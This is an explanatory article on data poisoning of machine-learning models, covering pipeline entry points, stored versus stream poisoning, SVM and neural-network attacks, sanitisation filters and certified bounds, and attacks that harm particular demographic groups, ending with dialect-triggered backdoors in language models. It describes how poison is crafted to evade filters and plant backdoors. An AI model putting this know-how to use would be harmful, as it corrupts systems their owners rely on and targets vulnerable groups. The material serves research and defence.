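# Data poisoning across the machine-learning pipeline, and why attacks on training data usually do more than attacks on a live stream

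## The training pipeline and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model serves the attacker. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from hand-written rules. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training algorithm sets those numbers so that the model's answers fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore influence the parameters without touching the code or the computers. Research on poisoning began in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

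Spam filters are the easiest example to understand, because strangers write much of their training data. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that finds all the promotional emails from one of its suppliers in the spam folder. A competitor of the supplier has flooded the company with junk mail containing the supplier's name, so the filter has learned to treat the name as a sign of spam.

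### From inbox to filter and back

The people who build such a filter first need messages, which they might take from users' inboxes, public archives or a commercial vendor. Careful collection under controlled conditions is too expensive for many organisations. Anyone with an email account can contribute to a dataset of received mail by sending some. Once the messages are stored, an insider or someone with a stolen password can also reach them. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) adds, as another point of exposure, public data hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where many teams download datasets they did not assemble.

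Each message then needs a label, "spam" or "legitimate". Labels can come from users who press the "report spam" button, from paid crowdworkers, or from an outside vendor. Any of them can deliberately give false labels, and one person with a thousand accounts can do so from every account.

Preprocessing turns the labelled messages into numbers, such as a count of each word. For images, this step includes cropping, scaling and rotating. The people who write the preprocessing scripts and libraries can alter the data here. The model learns from the output of this step, which may differ from what a human reviewer saw earlier.

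During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The engineers can start from random parameters, or they can *fine-tune*, which means downloading a model someone else has trained and continuing its training on their own mail. They can also pay an outside firm to train the model, but then they may never learn which data the firm used. In federated learning, many devices compute updates on their own private data and a server combines the updates, so every participant has some influence on the result. NIST distinguishes *data poisoning*, where the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from *model poisoning*, where the attacker controls the parameters. An attacker who can edit the training code can also attack through the loss function or the random number generator.

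Before release, the engineers test the filter on messages they kept out of training. This catches crude damage, but it would probably miss the competitor's attack unless the test messages happened to include the supplier's promotions. Esfandiari and colleagues note that many poisoning attacks leave a model's validation performance unchanged.

In deployment the filter sorts real mail and its parameters stay fixed. A sender now controls only the message under judgement.

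But spam changes, so the operators retrain. They can add recent mail to the store and train again from the beginning. Corrupting that store is *stored-data poisoning*, also called offline poisoning, in which the corruption is complete before the training run starts. The operators can instead keep the current parameters and adjust them slightly with each new batch of mail. Corrupting those incoming batches is *stream poisoning*, or online poisoning.

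### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker has

An *indiscriminate* attack makes the filter worse in general. The filter sends so much good mail to the junk folder, and lets so much junk through, that people stop using it. Suppose the filter treats each message as a point in a space with one axis per word. The *decision boundary* is the surface where the answer changes from "legitimate" to "spam". Wrong labels on both sides can tilt the whole surface and increase errors overall.

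The supplier's competitor wants a *targeted* attack, which shifts the boundary around chosen inputs or a chosen group while the filter sorts everything else as before.

A *backdoor* attack has two steps. A spammer first gets messages containing an unusual string of characters into the training set under the label "legitimate", so the filter learns to treat the string as a sign of good mail. The spammer then adds the same string, called the *trigger*, to real junk, and the filter lets it through. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. The competitor doesn't need to control the test data, because the supplier already puts its own name in its mail. Esfandiari and colleagues cite backdoor attacks that altered as little as 0.1% of a dataset and succeeded nearly 98% of the time.

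*Clean-label* poisoning is a restriction on method, and an attacker with any of these goals may work under it. Every altered sample carries a label that looks correct. The competitor's flood qualifies, because each message really is spam, and an honest user who reports it completes the attack. Images need more craft. In a technique called feature collision, the attacker takes a picture $x$ of a parrot and adds faint noise $\delta$ until a neural network's internal representation $\phi$ of the picture nearly coincides with its representation of one particular photograph $z$ of a dog:

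$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\rVert^2$$

The image still looks like a parrot to a person and is still labeled "parrot", but after fine-tuning on it, the classifier mistakes that one dog for a parrot. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attack depends on a frozen $\phi$. If the victim's training updates the representation, the collision goes away.

The *poisoning budget* is how much data the attacker may add or change. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, state it as a count of at most $K$ examples in the stream. Others state it as a share of the training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, class anything up to 10% as small, though for a large mail provider that would be an enormous amount of mail. Shares can also mislead when someone compares a stored dataset with a stream, because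 two correct percentages for the same stream attack can suggest very different attackers. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. If an attacker poisons 10% of a stored dataset, about 10% of everything the model trains on is poison. In one of their stream experiments, the model trained on clean data for 40 epochs (full passes over the training data) and then on wholly poisoned batches for 2. The attacker controlled 100% of the data during the attack and $2/(40+2)$, or about 4.76%, of the data overall.

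Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the model, its parameters and the training method. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mostly to find the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Cinà and colleagues find that most black-box poisoning in practice relies on a surrogate model. The attacker gathers similar data, trains the surrogate on it, computes the poison against the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the real target.

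### The attacker's problem in symbols

Most of the mathematical literature starts from one formula. Write $S_{\text{train}}$ for the clean training set, $S_{\text{val}}$ for a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker measures success, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. $P$ is the attacker's way of altering the data. For a stored dataset, Pang and colleagues give the attacker's goal as

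$$\max_{P}\ L(S_{\text{val}};\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ L(P(S_{\text{train}});\theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains in good faith and finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the poisoned data. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who picks the poison that makes those parameters do worst on clean examples. The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through the victim's training.

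For a targeted attack, the attacker instead *minimises* the sum of two losses, one on ordinary examples with their true labels and one on the chosen targets with the wrong labels the attacker wants. Good performance on the ordinary examples hides the attack. A backdoor attack uses the same objective, with the trigger added to the targets.

This is a two-level ("bilevel") problem, and solving it directly takes a lot of computation. To score one candidate poison, the attacker would in principle have to train a model to completion, then alter the poison slightly and train again. Researchers first found a workable shortcut for the support vector machine, a classifier much simpler than a modern neural network. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could do significant damage to deep networks under practical conditions, partly because the attacks that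 did work on such networks required control of a large fraction of the training set.

On a stream, the victim no longer solves the right-hand problem to the end. The parameters move one step per batch:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L(S_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the batch that arrives at time $t$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\beta$ is the step size. Wang and Chaudhuri point out that a change to one example therefore affects every later state of the model, and that order matters, so some positions in the stream are more useful to an attacker than others. With a stored dataset, the training algorithm usually shuffles the examples, so an attacker who has only corrupted the data cannot control when the model trains on the poisoned ones.

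### What "real time" can mean

People who contrast poisoning with "real-time attacks" may have any of three situations in mind.

In stream poisoning, a mail filter updates itself on incoming mail, some of which is hostile. The attacker doesn't have to write the hostile mail in response to anything. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and could therefore write all the poison before the first message arrives. That assumption is unrealistic for a mail filter, because the attacker would have to know the contents of email that hasn't arrived yet.

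In *dynamic poisoning*, the attacker looks at the current model or data before choosing the next poisoned sample. Pang and colleagues study attackers of this kind, and *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies manipulation of the data according to the model's status as the major difference from ordinary poisoning of stored data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also has a category of "dynamic attacks", but much of it consists of backdoors whose trigger varies from one input to the next, which an attacker can plant in a stored dataset.

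The remaining situation involves no learning at all. In *inference-time manipulation* the parameters stay where they are and the attacker alters the input, as when a spammer misspells the words that the filter looks for. With $x$ for the original input and $y$ for its true label, the attacker looks for

$$x^*\in\arg\max_{x'}\ L(x',y;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon$$

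where $\epsilon$ limits how far the new input may stray from the old. There is only one level to this problem, because $\theta$ is a constant. When the message has gone through, the filter is exactly what it was before.

Stream poisoning and dynamic poisoning are both attacks on training because they work by changing the model's parameters, even though they happen while the system is in use. So "attacks during training are more effective than attacks in real time" can mean that poisoning is more effective than inference-time manipulation, or that poisoning a stored dataset is more effective than poisoning a stream, and each claim needs its own evidence.

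### More covert and destructive than what?

Zhao and colleagues write that data poisoning attacks are "more covert and destructive" than *evasion attacks*, the usual name for inference-time manipulation of this kind, and *model attacks*, which tamper with a model's parameters or structure. The passage does not discuss stream poisoning. They give no measurement to support the comparison; their reason is that poisoning embeds biases or backdoors that persist across deployments.

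The survey comes closer to the question of streams in its directions for future research, where it describes models that learn continually as "more resistant to traditional poisoning techniques" because they keep updating, while others train once on a fixed dataset. It offers this as a motivation for new work and, again, does not test it. The survey also distinguishes only loosely between training and use. Its chapter on language models counts prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in the text that a model reads) as data poisoning, although prompt injection changes no parameters.

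"Effective" also needs a definition. The obvious measure is peak damage, which is the largest fall in accuracy or, for a targeted attack, the share of chosen inputs that the model gets wrong. On a stream, the result depends on when the damage is measured. Wang and Chaudhuri score some attacks only on the final model and others on the total harm over the whole stream. A collapse from which the model recovers adds a good deal to the second score but nothing to the first.

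The resources a poisoning attacker may need include a poisoning budget, computing time, knowledge of the model and access to the training data. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a filter doesn't need that access. Cinà and colleagues observe that fixed triggers take little computation but can be easier to detect, while optimised poison takes more computation but can be stealthier and more effective. Whether an attack is noticed also depends on who checks what. Clean-label poison may get past a person who reads every sample, and a targeted attack may get past an engineer who watches overall accuracy. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy almost by definition, so an outside firm that trained a model for a customer could hardly use one without the model failing the customer's validation.

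Persistence is how long the damage lasts. The misspelt word works on one message and the spammer has to repeat it in the next, whereas poisoned parameters go on producing errors until someone retrains or repairs the model. How long the damage lasts varies a good deal between poisoning attacks. The effects of feature collision gradually fade if the victim retrains on clean data, while the LatentBackdoor attack is designed to survive fine-tuning of the network's last layers. Zhao and colleagues propose that the field adopt common metrics, and suggest success rate, stealth, loss of robustness and computational overhead. They omit persistence, which is odd because their case that poisoning is the worse threat depends so heavily on it.

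## How poisoned points move a decision boundary: the support vector machine

The effect of a few bad points on a decision boundary is easiest to calculate for a very simple classifier. In this example, each data point is a single number, and the classifier assigns a new point to the class whose training mean is nearer. Classes A and B have 100 training points each, with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 0. If both classes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of each falls on the wrong side.

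An attacker now adds ten points at +8 and labels them A. The mean of everything labelled A becomes

$$\frac{100\times(-2)+10\times 8}{110}\approx -1.09$$

and the boundary moves to 0.45. Errors on B rise to about 6.1% while errors on A fall to about 0.7%. The average of the two only goes from 2.3% to 3.4%, so an engineer who watches overall accuracy sees a much milder problem than the members of B do, and an attacker who wants to hurt one group can exploit that.

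Where the points lie matters as much as how many there are. Ten points labelled A at position $p$ shift the boundary by $(p+2)/22$, which grows without limit as $p$ increases. A single point at +200 would bring A's mean to 0 and the boundary to +1, leaving nearly 16% of B on the wrong side. The defender can limit the shift by rejecting any point labelled A beyond +4. The attacker then does best by putting all ten points at exactly +4, which moves the boundary only to 0.27, though this is still 60% of the original shift.

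### One point against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) also separates two classes with a boundary, but it looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side, and accepts some violations of the margin at a price. Most training points end up with no influence. A point well inside its own class could disappear and the boundary would stay where it was. The points that do hold the boundary in place, because they lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge, are the *support vectors*. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, the classifier takes the sign of

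$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two points are and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of training point $i$. The weight is zero for a point without influence, somewhere between 0 and $C$ for a point on the edge of the margin, and $C$ for a point past the edge. A poisoned point has to become a support vector to have any effect.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out where to put such a point. Their attacker copies an example from the class under attack, gives it the other class's label, and adds it to the training set at position $x_c$. The attacker also holds a validation set of clean examples and wants to maximise the loss on it:

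$$L(x_c)=\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the poisoned point included. Moving the point changes $f_{x_c}$, so this is again the two-level problem.

The SVM allows a shortcut because its weights and offset $b$ change smoothly when $x_c$ moves by a tiny amount, provided that no training point passes from one of the three weight categories to another. The attacker can find the rate of change by solving a system of linear equations over the points on the margin's edge, then use it to compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned point's position. The attacker moves the point a short fixed step in that direction, updates the SVM, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The procedure can stall if the point starts too close to the region of the class whose label it carries, because its weight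 may drop to zero and the gradient then vanishes. With a straight boundary, the loss can also keep rising as the point moves further away, as in the nearest-mean example, so Biggio and his co-authors had to limit how far it could go.

They tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0). Each SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack changed the poisoned images to look more like the digit they were labelled as. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1. Adding more poisoned images steadily raised the error, though results varied a lot between runs.

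The damage is far out of proportion to the single poisoned image, which is roughly 1% of a training set of about a hundred. But that training set is tiny, and the victim doesn't inspect it. The attacker also knows all of the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, and sets the poisoned point's label. They regard the need to control the label as an important practical limitation, because a spammer who can send any message still can't make the recipient file it under "legitimate". A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), adds that such attacks can also affect classifiers that keep updating while in use.

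### Flipped labels and chosen points

In the digit experiments, the attack starts from an ordinary image with a flipped label, so the error at the first step is the error caused by one random label flip, the crudest form of poisoning. Any change in error after that comes from optimising the point. The optimised point did much more damage than the label flip alone.

An attacker who only flips labels has to leave the points where they are, which limits how far the boundary moves. In the nearest-mean example, ten typical members of B at +2, labelled A, move it by 0.18, while the ten points at +8 move it by 0.45. The attacker can still choose which labels to flip, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that maximise an SVM's error. But this doesn't seem to be enough against a defender who filters the data. In *Stronger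 Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) let an attacker take examples from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the training data. This attack was quick to compute but significantly weaker than one that also chose the inputs.

All of this concerns indiscriminate attacks. The ranking can reverse for a targeted attack on a large neural network. If the attacker controls the labels, the obvious attack is to add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. A network that memorises its training data will then misclassify the target.

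### Networks with room for the poison

The SVM shortcut doesn't work for deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact two-level problem as intractable for them, and recounts that early failures led some researchers to conclude that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do. But a network with enough parameters can fit both clean and poisoned examples, so the poison may change its answer on one input and almost nothing else, whereas a small classifier has to compromise between the two and makes more errors overall.

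*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature collision, the technique in the parrot and dog example. The victim took a network already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. That layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, and the victim trained it on 1,801 images, one of them poisoned. Because there were more weights than images, many settings of the weights could classify every training image correctly, including the poisoned one.

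The researchers repeated the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the victim model usually misclassified the target with over 99% confidence. Accuracy on the test set fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, even though the boundary in the last layer rotated by an average of 23 degrees. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a boundary can turn that far and still separate nearly all the dogs from nearly all the fish.

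When the victim retrained all the layers, a single poisoned image no longer collided with the target, and the attack failed. The network grouped the poisoned frog with the other frogs again and kept the target, an airplane, with the airplanes. The attackers then used about 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each with a 30% overlay of the target, and succeeded around 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs. The last layer's boundary hardly moved in these cases. Instead, the earlier layers changed so that they placed the target on the wrong side of it. The decision boundary in the space of raw images did move, since the same pixels now produced a different answer, but inspecting only the last layer would have shown almost no change.

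These success rates did not hold up in a common test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original conditions for the fully retrained network, and feature collision succeeded 92% of the time. Ordinary training steps, such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, reduced this to 51%. When the target photograph was mirrored, the attack worked 7% of the time, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to hide a physical object from a camera. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly damaged, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

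They then ran several attacks under the same rules, with randomly chosen targets and a tighter limit on how much each image could change. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the first two columns, the victim retrains only the last layer.

| Attack | Attacker knows the network | Attacker doesn't know the network | Victim trains from scratch |
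|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images, and Witches' Brew, by Geiping and others, chooses poison whose training updates push the network towards the desired mistake. The choice of victim evidently matters more than the choice of attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues judge that many published methods pose no practical threat, but that some newer ones should worry practitioners. They also found that success changed with dataset size even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%, so a percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's budget even when comparing two stored datasets.

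Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that averages over random targets obscure the worst case, because some inputs are far easier to poison than others. Shafahi's team had already found that their attack succeeded on 70% of the airplanes that the network had classified with least confidence, compared with 53% of random ones. An attacker who can choose among targets will therefore do better than the average, but may do much worse if they need a particular target.

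### Removing the outliers

Refusing points beyond +4, as in the opening example, is a simple case of *data sanitisation*, in which the defender discards suspicious points before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked what is the most damage any attack could do against such a filter. They studied two filters together. One discards points too far from the centre of their class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres.

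Suppose there are $n$ clean points and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ more, all from the region $\mathcal F$ that the filter accepts. With $\ell$ for the loss on a single point, the bound is

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in S_{\text{train}}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The victim picks the parameters that minimise the total loss on clean and poisoned points, so this total can't be larger than it would be at any other $\theta$. At that other $\theta$, each poisoned point adds at most as much loss as the worst point in $\mathcal F$. Losses are never negative, so the victim's loss on the clean points alone is no greater than the total. Every $\theta$ therefore gives an upper bound on this clean loss, and the defender searches for the lowest one. The search also finds the worst points, which form an actual attack that can be compared with the bound.

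The certified bound applies to loss on the training data, and it carries over to new data only if the two are close and the filter hasn't removed important clean points. The bound also assumes that the victim finds the minimum, which rules out deep networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local solution. Computing it requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a tool for designing defences rather than a guarantee for a system in use.

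When the filters used the true class centres, the effect of poisoning depended heavily on the dataset. For handwritten 1s and 7s, no attack tested pushed an SVM's error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, and the certified upper bound on the error was 7%. For IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to construct poisoned points that the filter won't remove.

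Real defenders have to estimate the centres from the data they receive, including any poison. In the nearest-mean example, a filter that accepts points within three spreads of A's true mean would reject anything above +1. But if the defender estimates the mean and spread after an attacker adds ten points at +7.9, the mean comes out at −1.1 and the spread at 3, and the filter accepts all ten. Steinhardt's group found the same effect on the digits. With estimated centres and 30% poison, their attack drove the error to 40%, although with 5% or less they could still certify the dataset as safe. A small set of hand-verified examples would give the defender a fixed reference, and *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning training data by its similarity to verified examples.

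In 2018, the same three researchers designed attacks of their own. They limited the poison to 3% and tested each attack separately against five filters, each of which discarded 5% of every class. They counted only the damage that remained under the most effective filter. Error still rose from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

Some filters look for points without close neighbours, and the attacker gets past these by bunching the poison together. Koh and colleagues proved that, against a two-class SVM with a fixed and convex accepted region, copies of just two distinct points can achieve whatever a scattered attack can. Filters based on distance from the class centre are harder to fool, so the attacker treats their limits as constraints and optimises within them. Another filter removes points that the trained model fits badly. To evade it, the attacker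 first chooses a bad model that still fits most of the clean data, then looks for poison that would make the victim learn that model. The bad model fits the poison well, so the filter doesn't remove it. This method is also much faster, taking 27 seconds to reach 17% error on the Enron emails, compared with 286 minutes for a gradient method descended from the 2012 attack.

The reply does not contradict the earlier certificates. At 3% poison, accuracy on the handwritten 1s and 7s barely fell, as the 2017 bounds had predicted. The attackers also had strong advantages, including knowledge of the test set and the victim's training procedure. When the victim used a different loss function from the one they expected, the filter for badly fitted points cut the damage considerably. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person might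 have caught what the filters missed. However, stronger regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from depending too much on single points, often made the attacks more damaging, because the model became less able to fit the poison and the clean data together.

A ceiling on average error reveals little about targeted attacks, which can succeed while average error stays well below it. In malware detection, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a targeted attack that succeeded 92.08% of the time on average against undefended detectors. Its poisoned samples are valid programs that resemble normal training data. Neither discarding the most suspicious 5% of each class nor training separate models on five parts of the data and combining their votes reliably stopped it. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls most defences applied during training largely ineffective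 against clean-label poison, although the attacks it cites for this are several years old. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) makes the general claim that poisoning can survive data-level defences. Its tests include some in which the defender has a full description of the attack and uses another language model to filter the data.

Certificates now extend beyond the SVM. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) offers one framework for certifying against poisoning and for two related problems, removing data from a trained model and protecting privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors. Many earlier certificates for neural networks relied on approximations, so a failure to certify could mean either that an attack existed or that the approximation was too loose. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks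 Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that removes this ambiguity for standard training procedures. It encodes the training run as an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables. Such problems can require a great deal of computation as they grow, so exact answers for large networks are probably some way off.

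## Poisoning that harms one group: subpopulations, fairness and dialect

Suppose a lender trains a classifier on 10,000 past loans, of which 100 went to beekeepers, who all repaid. An attacker adds 101 false records of beekeepers who defaulted. These make up about 1% of the dataset but just over half of the beekeeper records. If the classifier judges beekeepers only by what most other beekeepers did, it will reject them all, while treating everyone else as before.

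Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, built an attack on this idea. Write $F(x)=1$ if an input belongs to the chosen group, $f$ for the model trained on clean data and $f_p$ for the poisoned one. *Target damage* is the rise in the group's error rate:

$$\Pr[f_p(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]$$

*Collateral damage* is the same difference for everyone outside the group, where $F(x)=0$. The researchers measured both on new test data, so the attack had to work on group members the attacker had never seen, whereas feature collision targets one known photograph.

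The attacker can add training points but can't see the victim's data or parameters, and works from a separate dataset of the same kind. The attacker can pick a group with FeatureMatch, which uses annotations such as age, race or education, or with ClusterMatch, which doesn't need annotations. For ClusterMatch, the attacker trains a network and sorts examples into 100 clusters based on the network's internal representations of them. With either method, the attacker then copies members of the group from the separate dataset, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set.

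The table shows ClusterMatch results when the attacker added as many poisoned points as the group had honest ones. Damage is in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Task | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects in photographs | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, gender from faces | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| UCI Adult, income from census data | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 12.9 | 0.5 |

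In the most damaging CIFAR-10 attack, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised one cluster's error by 74 percentage points. But the reported figures are for the worst-hit clusters, selected after the results were known. The face test set has only about 60 images per cluster, so chance probably inflates some of the figures.

Attacks on a particular demographic group did less damage. On the census data, with two poisoned examples for each honest one, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points in the five worst-hit FeatureMatch groups, compared with 36.7 for ClusterMatch. Accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On the face data, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. It fell by the same 40 points at all three amounts of poisoning tested, which suggests that the test set contained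 only a handful of these people.

### When a small group is hard to harm

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that among groups defined by annotations, the smallest were the hardest to attack, so local evidence isn't all that matters. In its 1,626 poisoning experiments, the attacker flipped labels already in the dataset. Even with two-thirds of their labels wrong, the smallest groups lost only about 4 points of accuracy on average in a set of internet comments and 9 in a set of celebrity photographs. Heavier poisoning made little difference. The models evidently failed to generalise from the poisoned members to the rest of the group.

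Model size mattered most for groups in the middle. One such group was 314 non-toxic comments mentioning Buddhists. The same attack lowered accuracy on this group by 2 points in a very small language model and by 82 points in a larger one. A larger model has more capacity to learn a separate rule for comments that mention Buddhists. Jagielski's team had also found larger models easier to attack.

Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the damage also depends on how plainly the data identifies the group. In the census data, sex and education are columns in the table, and a group making up 3% of the training set could lose 80 points in an attack. In the photographs, the model has to infer age and skin tone from pixels, and a group of similar relative size lost about 25 points.

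For linear classifiers, a group's size alone predicts very little about how much poison an attack on it needs. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked 2,736 census groups in a linear SVM and recorded how much poison it took to make the model misclassify half of each group. Two groups of female clerical workers were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. For those listed as "unmarried", the attack needed poison equal to 2% of the clean data, or roughly 300 points. For those listed as "not in family", it needed 7%, or roughly 1,100.

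Attacks tended to be harder when misclassifying the group also made the model worse for everyone else. To measure this, the researchers looked for a model that misclassified the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, then compared its loss on that data with the clean model's. If the difference was small, the attack was easy. A straight boundary can cut off a group at the edge of the data without much harm to others, but it can't cut off a group in the middle without also misclassifying the people around it, whose clean records pull the boundary back.

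So an attacker can easily harm the beekeepers if the classifier can recognise them and has enough freedom to treat them separately. If the lender removes that freedom, the classifier may serve beekeepers worse even without an attack.

### Why filters struggle

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learners cannot be defended against subpopulation poisoning. Suppose $n$ training points fall into $k$ groups, and the learner's answer for each group depends only on the labels inside it. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ points. If an attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label, the evidence for both answers is equal, and the learner cannot tell which labels are genuine. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, and even when the poisoned points outnumbered a group two to one, they never reduced accuracy on that group to zero.

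The researchers also tested existing filters. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples the model fits worst. The researchers even gave it the number of examples to discard. With two poisoned faces for each honest one, TRIM removed all 48 points of damage to one cluster, but damage to another rose from 24 points to 26. A small synthetic dataset shows how a filter can make the damage worse. When 30 poisoned examples outnumber 20 honest ones, the model learns the poisoned answer and fits the honest examples worst, so the filter discards them.

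In another test, activation clustering, a defence designed for backdoors, caught every poisoned face. It also discarded about a quarter of the training set, and the damage to the targeted group fell only from 22 points to 19.

### Attacking a fairness measure

The attacks so far raise one group's error rate. An attacker can also aim at the gap between two groups. Write $\hat Y=1$ for a favourable decision, such as granting a loan, and $G$ for a person's group, either unprivileged ($u$) or privileged ($p$). *Demographic parity* holds if both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, so that this difference is zero:

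$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=u)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=p)$$

*Equalised odds* takes the true outcome into account. It requires the lender to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group (the true positive rate, TPR) and the same share of people who wouldn't (the false positive rate, FPR). A common summary is the average odds difference:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(\mathrm{FPR}_u-\mathrm{FPR}_p)+(\mathrm{TPR}_u-\mathrm{TPR}_p)\bigr]$$

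This is zero under equalised odds, but also when the two gaps cancel. Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted the gradient method that Biggio and others had used against the SVM, but gave the attacker a different validation loss to maximise:

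$$\sum_{i\in u}\ell(x_i,+1;\theta)+\lambda\sum_{j\in p}\ell(x_j,-1;\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ balances the sizes of the groups. The attacker pretends that every unprivileged person deserves a favourable decision and every privileged person an unfavourable one, then makes the model as wrong as possible about both. The boundary tilts so that more unprivileged people are refused and more privileged people accepted.

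They tested this on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, which records whether each was rearrested within two years. The attacks widened the gaps on both measures but affected accuracy less. On the synthetic data, the effect was stronger where the groups already differed more. Solans and colleagues plot the disparities without giving a single summary figure, so it's hard to compare them with the damage in the subpopulation experiments. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. Attackers without access to the model could use a surrogate, but once the poison passed about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy dropped sharply. That is also far more poison than the 0.5% in the CIFAR-10 example. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) later described a framework for attacking both accuracy and fairness.

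### Dialect in language models

A language model has no column for race, but the way people write can reveal it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as the trigger for a backdoor. As with the supplier's promotional emails, the victims supply the trigger themselves by writing as they normally do.

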